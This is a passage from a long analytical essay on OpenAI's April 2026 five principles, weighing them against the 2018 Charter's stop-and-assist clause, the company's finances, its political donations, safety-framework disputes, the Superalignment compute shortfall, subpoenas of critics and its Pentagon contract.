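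OpenAI's five principles can conflict, and Altman does not rank them. If OpenAI had a model that would greatly speed up medical research but could also help someone design a pathogen, empowerment and universal prosperity would favor releasing it, while resilience would favor holding it back. Altman says that resilience may sometimes take priority, but he does not indicate when. Flexibility alone is not a good objection to the principles, because people write broad principles when they cannot foresee every case, and Altman has a reasonable argument that AI is unusually hard to foresee.

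OpenAI did not fully rank its principles in the Charter either, and that document has a similar conflict between staying at the cutting edge and avoiding a race. But OpenAI did give some guidance on resolving such conflicts. It called its duty to humanity "primary", and in the stop-and-assist clause it explained when it should stop trying to lead. Barlow's complaint is therefore more convincing as a criticism of missing priorities than of soft language.

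In *Their principles*, the pseudonymous commentator caput found the promise to revise the principles more troubling than the principles themselves, and accused OpenAI of announcing in writing which one it would abandon next. That accusation goes too far, because Altman wrote only about giving up "some" empowerment during certain periods. caput did credit the company with candour for admitting that its principles could change. Readers would have been worse off if Altman had written five emphatic principles and changed them later without warning.

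Barlow's phrase "than it had before" raises a separate difficulty. OpenAI gained room for manoeuvre only if the Charter had stopped applying.

### Whether the principles replaced the Charter

Many early reports assumed, or wrote as if, the principles had replaced the Charter. Desmarais described the post as an update to an existing "Our Principles" document, although the 2018 document was the Charter. caput called the post "the 2026 charter". Altman had not said that the principles replaced the Charter, and OpenAI had not taken the Charter down. Willison noted on 27 April that the Charter's text had not changed since at least March 2019. On 24 June it was still on OpenAI's website, with the stop-and-assist clause in place, under a line saying that it describes "the principles we use to execute on OpenAI's mission".

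OpenAI was therefore publishing two sets of principles for at least two months, both written in the present tense, without explaining in either how they were related.

OpenAI's agreement with the California Attorney General requires the company to publish the Charter, so removing it from the website would have been a fairly clear breach. The agreement has no expiry date, neither side can end it without the other's written consent, and disputes go to the Superior Court in San Francisco.

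It is less clear whether rewriting the Charter would break the agreement. The agreement refers to the Charter "as published" at a particular web address, which might mean the October 2025 text or whatever OpenAI chooses to put there. The Foundation must give California 21 days' notice of certain changes, but changes to the Charter are not among them. OpenAI could perhaps have reworded the stop-and-assist clause without telling the state first, and then argued about whether it had broken the agreement.

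American lawyers also call a company's certificate of incorporation its charter, which has added to the confusion. Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI’s Nonprofit Era* reported that some protections were "now enshrined in the charter" of the new company, referring to the certificate and not the OpenAI Charter of 2018.

The officials who negotiated the restructuring took the 2018 Charter seriously. Not For Private Gain quotes a lawyer in the Delaware attorney general's office who called it "one of the key concessions that we got". The campaigners' next report, Not For Private Gain (2026), still treated the Charter as a requirement in September, five months after Altman's post.

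The principles did not replace the Charter as far as OpenAI's obligations go, but they seem to have taken precedence in everyday use. OpenAI's public policy agenda, published on 3 June, restated the mission and then said that "five core principles", meaning Altman's, guided the company's work (OpenAI, 2026). Staff or policymakers who took that statement at face value would have consulted the April post first.

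Altman's post promised transparency but did not say whether the five principles replaced the Charter. If he meant them to, his promise required him to explain why OpenAI was giving up the stop-and-assist clause. If he meant the Charter to stand, one sentence saying so would have prevented much of the confusion in the coverage.

### Could anyone enforce the clause?

The clause was probably never as binding as reports that OpenAI had dropped a commitment make it sound. The Charter, published in 2018, was not a contract with any other laboratory, so a rival that believed it met the clause's conditions would have had little basis for suing. Delaware's attorney general could take action against the nonprofit for straying from its mission, but would have had to show that ignoring the clause counted as straying.

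From 2019, investors and employees signed agreements accepting that the Charter came before their own returns, so they would have had a poor case against OpenAI for honoring it. This strengthened the clause by protecting a board that wanted to step aside, but it gave outsiders no obvious way to force a board to do so.

The 2025 restructuring weakened the clause inside OpenAI. The nonprofit gave up management-level control of the company, as Not For Private Gain explains, so its board could no longer simply order the company to stop competing. But the restructuring probably strengthened the clause outside OpenAI, because two states now had written assurances about the Charter. The California Attorney General stated in the agreement that he was relying on OpenAI's representations, which OpenAI had asserted were "true and accurate in all material respects".

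This helps reconcile two statements that seem to conflict. According to the summary of 80,000 Hours' *OpenAI*, a November 2025 interview with the lawyer Tyler Whitmer, the clause "remains binding". Yet Whitmer also signed the Not For Private Gain statement, which concluded that the clause does not by itself legally bind the company. The summary also notes that the attorneys general can sue OpenAI for violating their agreements, so the company's promises to the two states may be what makes the clause binding.

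Such a lawsuit would be difficult. Strictly speaking, OpenAI promised California only that it would publish the Charter. The statement that the company "will use" its principles appears only in a description of the document, and OpenAI could argue that it keeps its promise by leaving the page online. An attorney general could reply that it would be pointless to make a company publish principles it was free to ignore. Delaware's wording supports that reply, since Not For Private Gain read it as requiring the company to adopt the Charter. But a judge would still have to decide whether a rival was "value-aligned" and "close" to AGI, and the Charter gives only a tentative example of a trigger.

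The outcome might also depend on whether stepping aside counts as a safety decision. If it does, the company's directors would have to ignore shareholders' interests when making it, and the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee would have a say. There is a good argument that it does, because OpenAI put the clause under the heading "Long-term safety" and justified it by the danger of a race that left no time for precautions. But Not For Private Gain pointed out in September 2026 that OpenAI had not publicly explained how it interprets "safety and security". They asked the company to do so in its first annual report on the mission, and to say there whether it was still committed to stop-and-assist and how it had prepared. They had already asked in November 2025 how OpenAI would carry out the commitment.

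## The charge that the principles justify OpenAI's business

Most of the first reports compared Altman's post with the Charter, but The Decoder, an AI news site, compared it with OpenAI's business. Its article *Sam Altman outlines five principles that double as justification* describes the principles as "a rationale for some of OpenAI's more unconventional business moves".

A critic could make a stronger accusation from this than The Decoder did. Altman warns that a few companies could end up controlling superintelligence. His remedy is to get AI to as many people as possible, which is also how OpenAI makes money. More customers need more data centers, so each contract OpenAI signs would count as a step against concentrated power. By this reasoning, OpenAI could win the entire market and call the result decentralization. Apart from Altman's rule about erring on the side of caution, little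 in the five principles seems to stop OpenAI from doing something profitable.

Altman openly uses the principles to justify OpenAI's business under "Universal prosperity". It is less clear whether he chose the principles to fit the business. OpenAI was already buying compute on a huge scale before April 2026, which fits that claim, but it had also been promising to benefit humanity since 2015, so the order of events does little to settle the question.

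### Access without competing providers

The Decoder's best observation is that Altman never offers "a pluralistic landscape of competing providers" as the alternative to concentrated power. He focuses on access, which lets OpenAI stay a central provider and still present itself as a force for decentralization.

This is accurate. The words "competition" and "competitor" do not appear in the post. Altman assumes that OpenAI has rivals, but he mentions these "other companies" and "other AGI efforts" only as partners in dealing with risks.

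The number of providers matters even if the number of users stays the same. Suppose OpenAI doubled its prices, or its models began refusing to discuss some lawful political cause. If a billion people depended on OpenAI alone, they would all still have access to AI but could do little about the change. With ten similar services to choose from, many would leave, and OpenAI would probably hesitate to make the change in the first place.

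Still, competition alone would not produce the future Altman says he wants. Five rival laboratories are also "a small handful of companies", and training the best models costs so much that there are unlikely to be hundreds. The Decoder's alternative would limit what each company could do to its customers, but it would give them no control over the technology.

Open weights would go further toward decentralizing power. A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and anyone who has them can run and modify the model without the developer's permission. Altman mentions weights once, when he says that OpenAI's worry about releasing GPT-2's was misplaced. He takes this as a reason for OpenAI to deploy its systems in steps, which keeps each one under its control, and not as a reason to release more weights. There is a good reason to keep that control, because nobody can recall weights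 after their release, and accidentally releasing a model that helps people make pathogens would be terrible. But he does not give that reason in the post, or explain how power can be decentralized while the developer keeps the weights of its strongest models.

BeInCrypto's *OpenAI Warns Superintelligence Could Concentrate Power Without Decentralization* reported that companies running AI on cryptocurrency networks pushed back against the post. These companies sell a rival form of decentralization, so they have a commercial interest in the argument too. BeInCrypto also took the first principle to cover concentrated control "including within the company itself", which is generous to Altman. He promises to resist the consolidation of power "in the hands of the few", which would include OpenAI if taken literally, but he proposes no limit on the company's size or market share.

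OpenAI had plenty of competition in 2026. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was about $17 billion, against OpenAI's $10 billion, though Anthropic counts sales made through its cloud partners and OpenAI counts only its own share of some such sales. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) attributes OpenAI's recovery that quarter partly to "aggressive price cuts". Altman had promised lower prices, but a company losing customers to a rival has good reason to cut prices whatever its principles are. This makes The Decoder's omission more important, because competition may explain some of what Altman attributes to OpenAI's beliefs. In November, seven months after the principles were published, he and Brockman did praise competition as a safeguard against concentrated power.

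### From universal prosperity to data centers

Under "Universal prosperity", Altman starts from the hope that everyone will have easy-to-use AI with a lot of compute behind it. A model uses computing time for every answer, and much more for a long task such as writing a program. For billions of people to use AI heavily, somebody has to build far more computing capacity than exists now, and it has to become much cheaper. Altman then explains three kinds of business decision as ways to reach that goal.

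The first is buying huge amounts of compute on relatively small revenue. The case for buying early is that data centers take years to plan and build, so a company that waits for customers will not have the capacity when they arrive. But the purchases serve universal prosperity only if they add to the world's supply and don't just move existing chips from other buyers to OpenAI. Over several years they probably do add to it, because large orders encourage manufacturers to expand. In the short run, they can leave fewer chips for other buyers. Morning Digest (2026), a summary of technology newsletters, reported in the week of the post that the spot price of Nvidia's B200 chips had risen 114% in six weeks, to $4.95 an hour, as demand from OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and other new models squeezed supply. The daily bill for a university laboratory renting eight of them around the clock would have risen from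 about $440 to $950.

Altman says that OpenAI integrates vertically "to lower costs and make our technology easier to use". A company that designs its own chips, for example, doesn't have to pay another company's profit margin on them. But users will pay less only if OpenAI chooses to pass on the savings or competitors force it to. Integration can also make it harder for customers to leave. That same week, according to Morning Digest, the analyst Ming-Chi Kuo said OpenAI was developing a smartphone for around 2028, with its own operating system and AI agents in place of apps. Such a phone might be very easy to use, but it would also let OpenAI decide which company's AI the owner sees first.

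Altman's last example is the push to build data centers around the world, which is the part of the post heise online gave the most attention. According to heise online, Altman suggests that giant data centers, high energy consumption and investments of many billions may seem to contradict a decentralized future, but are necessary to make powerful AI widely available. The second half of that summary is fair, but Altman doesn't mention energy or acknowledge any tension with decentralization. He concedes only that the spending looks odd next to the revenue, which is an easier objection to answer than the one heise online attributes to him.

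Data centers also bring the third principle into conflict with the first. Altman wants democratic processes to settle key decisions about AI, and many voters oppose data centers. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) cites a Gallup poll in which 70% of Americans opposed AI data centers in their local area. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reported that voters rejected data centers in 40 of 41 ballot measures at the November 2026 midterm elections. Altman could reply that where to build one data center is not a key decision about AI, but if most places refused, they would in effect be deciding how much AI there will be. He does not say whether OpenAI should then build less or push harder for approval.

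Even cheap and plentiful AI might not make everyone prosperous. If a law firm used it to replace half its clerks, the partners would keep most of the savings, and a free ChatGPT account would do little to make up for the clerks' lost wages. Altman partly accepts this when he says governments may need new economic models. OpenAI's infrastructure is therefore at most one of the conditions for universal prosperity, so the promise of that prosperity justifies the spending less than his wording suggests.

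### OpenAI's revenue and commitments

OpenAI's revenue was about $6.7 billion in the quarter when Altman published the post and $10 billion in the next. Its losses also grew, but more slowly. The figures below come from 凤凰网's *OpenAI第三季度营收首次达100亿美元，环比增长近50%* (2026), a Chinese news portal's account of reports by Bloomberg and The Wall Street Journal. The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter* likewise reported that the company had given investors the $10 billion figure.

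| | April to June 2026 | July to September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | about $6.7 billion | $10 billion |
| Adjusted operating loss | $10.1 billion | $10.9 billion |
| Adjusted operating margin | −150% | −109% |

OpenAI spent about $2.50 for every dollar it earned in the second quarter and $2.10 in the third. Despite the improvement, The Wall Street Journal judged that the company "remains far off from profitability" (quoted in Dina, 2026, *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*).

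OpenAI's spending commitments are much larger than its revenue. Within days of the post, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had roughly $600 billion in data center contracts and had missed its own targets for revenue and new users. According to Morning Digest's summary, chief financial officer Sarah Friar had questioned whether OpenAI could afford the contracts if growth did not pick up. OpenAI called the report "ludicrous". Shares in Oracle and CoreWeave, which rent out computing capacity, fell 4% and 6%.

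If OpenAI had to pay the $600 billion evenly over eight years (the real schedule may be quite different), it would owe $75 billion a year, nearly three times its annual revenue at the second quarter's rate. By the end of September, its annualized revenue had reached about $50 billion, so the yearly bill would be one and a half times that, assuming it had signed nothing more since April. This growth eased part of Friar's reported worry, but Altman's phrase "relatively small" was still a considerable understatement in April.

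### What a company seeking only profit would do

Much of this behavior would make sense for a company with no mission. Amazon spent many years putting most of what it earned into warehouses and low prices, a strategy that can be explained without a goal of universal prosperity. Investors will tolerate heavy losses if they expect a very large business at the end. The Straits Times reported that in November 2026 OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, and few investors would invest at that valuation unless they expected the company to become extremely profitable.

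The two motives would lead OpenAI to act differently mainly toward people who will never be profitable customers. In June, Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, introduced *Built for broad benefit* with the story of electricity reaching a rural American town in the 1920s. OpenAI acknowledged there that many of the benefits arrived unevenly. Most American farms still had no electricity in the mid-1930s, because private companies did not expect to make money from running lines to them. Many got it only after the federal government began lending to cooperatives owned by their users. A company guided by universal prosperity, rather than by profit alone, would serve people it did not expect to make money from, or help someone else serve them.

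ChatGPT's free version is some evidence that OpenAI does more than it has to, but not very strong evidence, because OpenAI shows advertisements in ChatGPT and free users may become paying ones. Stronger evidence would be a promise that cost OpenAI money and that outsiders could check. For example, OpenAI could promise to reserve a fixed share of its compute for people who cannot pay, to publish its costs and lower its prices as they fall, or to make it easy for customers to move their records and settings to a rival. Altman promises none of these things in the post.

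In OpenAI's defence, Altman is right that broad access needs infrastructure. Even a well-intentioned company with too few chips would have to ration its models, most likely by price, and the poorest users would lose access first. Years before it had a product to sell, OpenAI said in the Charter that it expected to need "substantial resources", so it did not invent the need in 2026 to excuse its spending.

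The scale of the spending can also count in OpenAI's favor. Olson (2026), in *OpenAI Has the Person to Curb Its Wild Spending*, called it "pharaonic" four days after the post. She wrote that the board's new members were increasing pressure on the company to deliver returns and might nudge Altman toward restraint. If she was right, the people most concerned with profit wanted less of the spending that critics attribute to the profit motive. That does not show that Altman was acting out of concern for humanity, since he might have been more ambitious than his board or more optimistic about demand.

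A company can sincerely want to do good and also want to make money. A drug company's researchers may want to cure a disease while its shareholders want to sell the cure, and the same laboratory serves both. The OpenAI Foundation held more than a quarter of OpenAI's shares after the 2025 restructuring, so some of the profit would pay for charitable work. But Altman's post gives only the wish to do good as a motive, although on 10 April he had also predicted enormous demand. The Decoder would have had much less to point out if he had written that the spending was good business and would also help spread the benefits of AI.

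He deserves some credit for raising the subject. He told readers that the spending looked weird and that revenue was small by comparison, just before The Wall Street Journal reported on the same mismatch. But he concedes only that OpenAI's choices look strange, not that the company might be tempted to see its own growth as good for everyone. He also leaves out the Charter's promise to minimize conflicts of interest, although OpenAI had far more money at stake than when it made that promise.

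### The new agreement with Microsoft

The Microsoft terms of 27 April, which apparently ended the provision about AGI, also changed where OpenAI could sell its products. OpenAI (2026) explained the change in language close to Altman's, as resting on "flexibility, certainty, and a focus on delivering the benefits of AI broadly". The main terms were these:

- OpenAI can sell all its products through any cloud provider. They still launch first on Azure, Microsoft's cloud, unless Microsoft cannot support what they need and chooses not to.
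- Microsoft's license to OpenAI's models and products is no longer exclusive.
- Microsoft stops paying OpenAI a share of its revenue. OpenAI's own payments to Microsoft stay at the same percentage but now have a total cap.

OpenAI gained new customers within 24 hours, when GPT-5.5 and the programming tool Codex became available on Bedrock, the service through which Amazon's cloud customers use AI models, according to Morning Digest. Morning Digest also said the deal settled a reported threat by Microsoft to sue over a $50 billion agreement between OpenAI and Amazon. So OpenAI had strong commercial reasons to renegotiate, whatever it believed about broad benefit.

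The agreement did widen access. A hospital that kept its records on Amazon's cloud could now use OpenAI's models there, without setting up a second system with another supplier. This illustrates The Decoder's distinction, because the hospital gained another seller of OpenAI's models but not another developer to choose from. The end of Microsoft's exclusive license could in principle lead to more developers, since OpenAI is now free to license its technology to companies that might compete with it, but it announced no plan to do so.

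### Money in elections

heise online suggested a political motive for the post. It wrote that Altman's commitment against concentrated power could be a reaction to growing political pressure and the prospect of regulation. This is plausible as an account of the timing and emphasis, but OpenAI had already promised in 2018 not to help anyone "unduly concentrate power", and heise online itself noted that Altman had earlier spoken in favor of international regulation. A similar suspicion had greeted the policy proposals OpenAI published earlier in April. Goldman (2026), in *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big*, reported that critics saw those as a cover for "regulatory nihilism".

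The Decoder could not see how democratic decision-making would work in practice while AI laboratories were "funneling millions into lobbying through Super PACs". A super PAC is an American political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if it does not coordinate its spending with candidates.

The AI industry's largest super PAC, Leading the Future, launched in August 2025. It wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws. NOTUS reported from the group's filing that it raised $50.3 million in 2025, half of it from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna. Eleven days before Altman published his principles, new filings showed that it had more than $51 million in hand, according to Bloomberg's *Andreessen, Horowitz Boost AI Super PAC to Over $50 Million* (2026). Its main opponent is Public First, which favors stronger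 safeguards and has support from Anthropic. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) traced some of that money, and Gizmodo's *OpenAI Really Doesn’t Like the Attention Its Co-Founder’s Political Donations Are Getting* lists what OpenAI's leaders gave.

| Donor | Recipient | Amount | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greg and Anna Brockman | Leading the Future | $25 million in 2025 | NOTUS |
| Greg and Anna Brockman | MAGA Inc., which supports Donald Trump | $25 million in 2025 | Gizmodo |
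| Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, venture capitalists | Leading the Future | $25 million in 2025 and $25 million by April 2026 | NOTUS, Bloomberg |
| Sam Altman | Trump's inauguration fund | $1 million after the 2024 election | Gizmodo |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive | Public First | $1 million | Sledge |
| Anthropic | A nonprofit associated with Public First | Millions of dollars, on condition that it not spend them on elections | Sledge |

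OpenAI replied to questions about Leading the Future on 1 June in *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026). It wrote that it had given nothing to any super PAC, candidate or campaign and had no employee-funded political committee. It also said that the Brockmans had acted in a personal capacity, and that OpenAI did not direct Leading the Future or have "visibility into their operations". The company promised to be open about any change in this approach.

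If that is right, The Decoder's phrase about laboratories funneling money is inaccurate in OpenAI's case, since the money came from its president and his wife. But Campaign Legal Center names OpenAI among the developers and individuals who together gave more than $180 million to super PACs and "dark money" groups, which spend on elections without disclosing their donors. OpenAI's denial mentions super PACs, candidates and campaigns but not dark money groups, so the two statements do not strictly contradict each other.

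Other critics rejected the idea that Brockman's politics were separate from OpenAI's. The Tech Oversight Project, a campaign group, called Leading the Future the brainchild of Chris Lehane, who runs OpenAI's global affairs. Its director, Sacha Haworth, said OpenAI could not expect people to believe that the group was not doing the company's bidding. According to Gizmodo, the Wall Street Journal reported a smaller role for Lehane, who took part in early conversations about founding the group. That makes "personal capacity" an incomplete description of how the group began, but it does not show that OpenAI controlled it afterwards.

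Whether the donations conflict with the principle of democratization depends on which half of the principle is considered. Altman wants "democratic processes", and American law treats election spending as part of the process. Voters still decide, and in 2026 they often rejected candidates backed by heavy spending. The two networks spent more than $20 million on one Democratic primary in New York, where Leading the Future opposed Alex Bores, who co-wrote the state's AI safety law. Public First, which supported him, spent more than its rival, but he lost to a candidate who also campaigned on AI safety. Stan reported that most of the Republicans whom either network supported also lost in November.

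But Altman also wrote of "egalitarian principles", which are much harder to reconcile with gifts of $25 million. Campaign Legal Center complains that a few donors with a stake in the rules drown out everyone else. That complaint applies whether OpenAI or its president gave the money, and it applies to Anthropic's side as well.

*Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026) reports that some OpenAI employees criticized Brockman's support for the super PAC Leading the Future as an attempt by the company's leaders to block regulation. Brockman told them in June that he felt terrible about the distraction and had no plans to give the second $25 million that the super PAC had announced. In July a group of employees said they would pool more than $200,000 for a rival super PAC, the Guardrails Alliance, though the Brockmans had already given Leading the Future more than a hundred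 times that amount.

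## Commentators set the principles against OpenAI's record

Some commentators focused on whether OpenAI's conduct matched Altman's post. Jayesh Shinde of Digit, a technology site, listed contradictions between the principles and Altman's actions. Grant Harvey (2026) proposed three tests in *Sam Altman Wrote OpenAI’s Principles. The Timing Is Hard to Ignore*, an article for the newsletter The Neuron that eWeek reprinted on 27 April. The tests were whether OpenAI's formal safety systems reflect its stated priorities, whether its internal culture matches those systems, and whether it answers to anyone outside the company when harm occurs.

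Nearly all the conduct in question came before the principles of 26 April 2026, so it could not have broken them. Past conduct can still expose a gap in the principles if OpenAI could repeat it without contradicting them. It can also give people reason to distrust OpenAI's promises in general.

### The Preparedness Framework

Harvey thought OpenAI did well on his first test. He called its Preparedness Framework, which it uses to decide when a model is dangerous enough to need special safeguards, "detailed, serious work". He wrote that OpenAI had updated the framework two weeks before the principles, but he seems to have got the year wrong, because the update that fits his description dates from 15 April 2025.

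The framework is much more exact than anything in Altman's post. According to OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company tracks three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model at the "High" level could make existing routes to severe harm easier, so OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before releasing it. A model at the "Critical" level could open up new routes, so OpenAI needs safeguards during development too. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the safeguards, but OpenAI's leaders make the final decision. They may adjust the requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable protection, provided they announce the change and keep OpenAI's safeguards more protective.

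But a company can write a good framework and not follow it. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) covers a dispute that better tests whether OpenAI follows its own. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it had rated High for cybersecurity. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, said that this rating meant the framework required safeguards against the model acting deceptively or sabotaging safety research, and that OpenAI did not appear to have them in place.

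OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was "ambiguous". It said it needed those safeguards only if a model could also work independently for long periods, and that its tests and its experts' judgment indicated that this one could not. It acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and was relying on substitute tests. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the AI policy nonprofit Encode, had read the same documents and disagreed that the wording was ambiguous.

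Under his principle of empowerment, Altman says OpenAI will err on the side of caution when it is uncertain. With GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI was uncertain about the model's autonomy and thought its own rule was unclear, and it resolved both doubts in favor of releasing the model without the extra safeguards. That was in February, before the principles were published in April. If OpenAI had done the same in May, critics could reasonably have argued that it had breached the principle.

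The dispute also had legal consequences, which a dispute about the principles probably would not have. Since January 2026, a California law, SB 53, has required large AI developers to publish safety frameworks and follow them, with fines that can reach millions of dollars. The state attorney general's office would not tell Nolan whether it was investigating.

### The New Yorker investigation

Harvey based his second test on an investigation of Altman that Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz published in The New Yorker on 6 April. They drew on more than 100 interviews and on internal documents. The documents included 70 pages of Slack messages that Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, had compiled to support his allegation that Altman misled the board about safety. Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026) quotes the reporters' description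 of Sutskever's memos as "an accumulation of alleged deceptions and manipulations".

Tech Brew, summarizing the investigation, reports that Dario Amodei, then a senior safety researcher at OpenAI, made the stop-and-assist clause his top safety demand when Microsoft invested in 2019. As the deal closed, he discovered that OpenAI had given Microsoft the right to block any merger with a rival under the clause. Earlier that year, OpenAI had publicly said it was willing to merge.

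If that account is right, Microsoft could have blocked the most generous form of assistance years before Altman left the clause out of his post. OpenAI could still have stopped competing or helped a rival in some other way, but it had weakened a public commitment through a private contract without changing the commitment's wording. In the fifth principle, adaptability, Altman promises to be transparent about when "our operating principles change." That promise might not cover a repeat of this, because OpenAI could again leave the principle as written and sign a contract that made it hard to honor.

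The New Yorker's evidence about OpenAI's culture is harder to weigh. Altman told the magazine that his "vibes don't match a lot of the traditional AI-safety stuff". The reporters also asked to meet researchers working on existential safety, meaning the prevention of human extinction or a similar catastrophe. Tech Brew quotes an OpenAI representative as answering, "That's not, like, a thing," while Harvey says the spokesperson was unfamiliar with the term. Either answer is embarrassing, but it came from one person in the press office and is weak evidence of what OpenAI's researchers were doing.

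Sutskever and Amodei later founded companies that compete with OpenAI, and Sutskever voted to fire Altman in 2023, so neither is a neutral witness. But they wrote the documents while they worked at OpenAI, and some board members found them convincing at the time. Tech Brew also reports that an outside investigation of the allegations against Altman, held after the board tried to remove him, ended without a written report. Outsiders therefore have no official findings to compare with The New Yorker's.

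Altman responded on his blog four days after the article appeared. In the passages that TheWrap quotes, he said he was not proud of "being conflict-averse" or of handling himself badly in the conflict with the board, and he apologized to people he had hurt. He was fairly candid about his temperament but did not answer the allegation that he had misled people about safety. That allegation gives readers grounds for distrust, particularly of the promise of transparency, since Altman would be one of the main people explaining why OpenAI had changed its principles.

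### The compute promised to the Superalignment team

In July 2023 OpenAI created a Superalignment team to work out how to control AI systems smarter than people. It promised the team "20% of the compute we’ve secured to date over the next four years". Less than a year later it disbanded the team, and Jan Leike, who had led it with Sutskever, resigned and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

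For *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, Kahn (2024) spoke to six people familiar with the team's work, who all said the team never received close to 20%. OpenAI's leaders repeatedly turned down the team's requests for extra chips, and one source said this had held back its more ambitious ideas. Most of the sources said the problem got worse after the failed attempt to fire Altman in November 2023, although one said it had existed from the beginning. OpenAI did not respond to a request for comment.

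The promise was badly drafted. One of Kahn's sources said nobody had told the team whether it meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or almost nothing until the end. If OpenAI had meant to spread the 20% evenly over 48 months, the team should have received roughly 4% of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023, since it lasted about ten months. According to Tech Brew, The New Yorker put the actual share at 1% to 2%, on OpenAI's oldest hardware. The two percentages may not refer to the same total, but if they do, OpenAI fell well short even on this lenient reading.

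OpenAI could say that it made the promise to the research effort, not to one team, and that it moved the team's 25 or so remaining members to other jobs in the company. Altman and Brockman did not offer that defence when they replied to Leike. They thanked him and described an approach that emphasised testing the models OpenAI was building more than theories about controlling future ones. That might have been a sensible change of strategy, but it would not explain why the team had struggled to get compute before the change.

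This is probably the clearest broken promise in the record, and it is relevant to the principle of resilience, where Altman writes that OpenAI needs to "continue to do great work on technical alignment" but doesn't commit any amount of compute, money or staff. OpenAI could give alignment researchers 1% of its compute and still be consistent with that sentence. Without a number, the new commitment is harder to break than the one from 2023, but also much less useful to the researchers who depend on it.

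### Legal demands on nonprofit critics

Altman invites scrutiny in the post, but in 2025 OpenAI served subpoenas, legal orders to hand over evidence, on some of the groups scrutinizing it. NBC News' *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* (2025) counted at least seven nonprofits that had criticized OpenAI and then received one. The nonprofits called the demands overly broad and a form of intimidation.

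The subpoenas were part of OpenAI's legal battle with Musk, who had sued to stop it from becoming a for-profit business. *OpenAI's Legal Battlefield* (Krietzberg, 2025) reports that OpenAI served two on Calvin in early August, one addressed to Encode and one to him personally. Platformer adds that a sheriff delivered the demand to the home of an advocate for SB 53, which was then before California's legislature. The Midas Project received a nearly identical subpoena. The Decoder reports that OpenAI used it to request the group's communications with journalists and lawmakers.

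Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, answered that Encode had taken Musk's side in the lawsuit and that OpenAI wanted to know whether its critics had conflicts of interest or ties to competitors. He said delivery by a sheriff was standard procedure and that OpenAI had not opposed SB 53, only commented on how it should fit with other standards. Ann O'Leary, an attorney for OpenAI, accused the groups of evading questions about who funded them, according to The Decoder, which cited the San Francisco Standard.

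OpenAI had some reason to ask whether Musk was funding its critics, since he runs a rival AI company and had offered $97.4 billion for OpenAI while suing it. But a group's conversations with lawmakers are a broader subject than its donors, and a small nonprofit may become more careful about criticizing OpenAI if doing so leads to legal bills. Koenig (2025) reported in *OpenAI Denied Discovery On Musk's Buy Offer, Meta's Role* that a federal magistrate judge had told the company to wait before seeking more evidence about Musk's bid. That ruling was not about the nonprofits, so it does not settle whether OpenAI's demands on them were fair.

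The subpoenas matter for democratization because people cannot make democratic decisions about AI if they are afraid to argue about it. Without evidence of OpenAI's motive, the subpoenas are only grounds for distrust. The text of the principles also has a gap, since Altman invites criticism but makes no commitment about how OpenAI will treat its critics.

Kahn reports that OpenAI's exit agreements allowed the company to claw back departing employees' shares if they criticized it in public. After Vox revealed this in 2024, Altman said that he had not known about the provision and was "genuinely embarrassed", and that OpenAI was removing it. The company corrected its course, as he promises in the principles that it will, but only after a journalist had found the problem.

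Two weeks before the principles came out, Platformer's Casey Newton, who discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic, responded to Altman's recent statement that the democratic process should remain more powerful than companies. Newton wrote that OpenAI used its resources to fight regulation, citing its lobbying against SB 1047, an earlier California safety bill, and its lobbying to weaken the European Union's AI Act. OpenAI had also recently backed an Illinois bill that would protect developers from liability for serious harm caused by their models, provided they had not acted recklessly or intentionally and had published safety reports.

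Newton concedes that lobbying is, to some extent, part of the democratic process. A company can oppose a bill and obey it once it passes, and some AI bills deserve opposition. But Altman goes beyond obeying the law when he writes in the principles that "we need to ensure" that AI laboratories do not make the key decisions alone. A company that took this seriously would presumably support some binding rules that it found inconvenient. Altman never says which rules OpenAI would support, so its lobbying doesn't breach the principle.

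### The Pentagon agreement

After Anthropic's refusal, OpenAI signed a deal with the Pentagon covering AI for classified systems. Altman announced it on X on 27 February 2026. In a post that The Intercept (2026) quotes, he called human responsibility for the use of force and the prohibition of domestic mass surveillance "two of our most important safety principles". Neither appears in the five principles OpenAI published two months later, or in the text beneath them.

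OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), which uses the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department, sets out three "red lines" and the contract terms that protect them. The contract lets the military use the system for "all lawful purposes", subject to limits narrower than the red lines.

| OpenAI's red line | Wording in the contract | What the wording leaves open |
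|---|---|---|
| No mass domestic surveillance | The system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance of U.S. persons" | Unintended surveillance of Americans, and surveillance of foreigners abroad |
| No directing of autonomous weapons | No independent direction of weapons where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control" | Weapons for which no rule requires human control |
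| No high-stakes automated decisions | No taking over of decisions that "require approval by a human decisionmaker" under the same rules | Decisions that no rule reserves for a person |

These limits are binding, since they are terms of a contract that OpenAI can end if the government violates them. But the terms on weapons and automated decisions mostly forbid what other rules already forbid. OpenAI replies that the contract refers to laws and policies as they stand today, so the government could not loosen the limits by changing those laws and policies. The contract language OpenAI published cites a dated version of the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, but its more general references to law and policy are undated.

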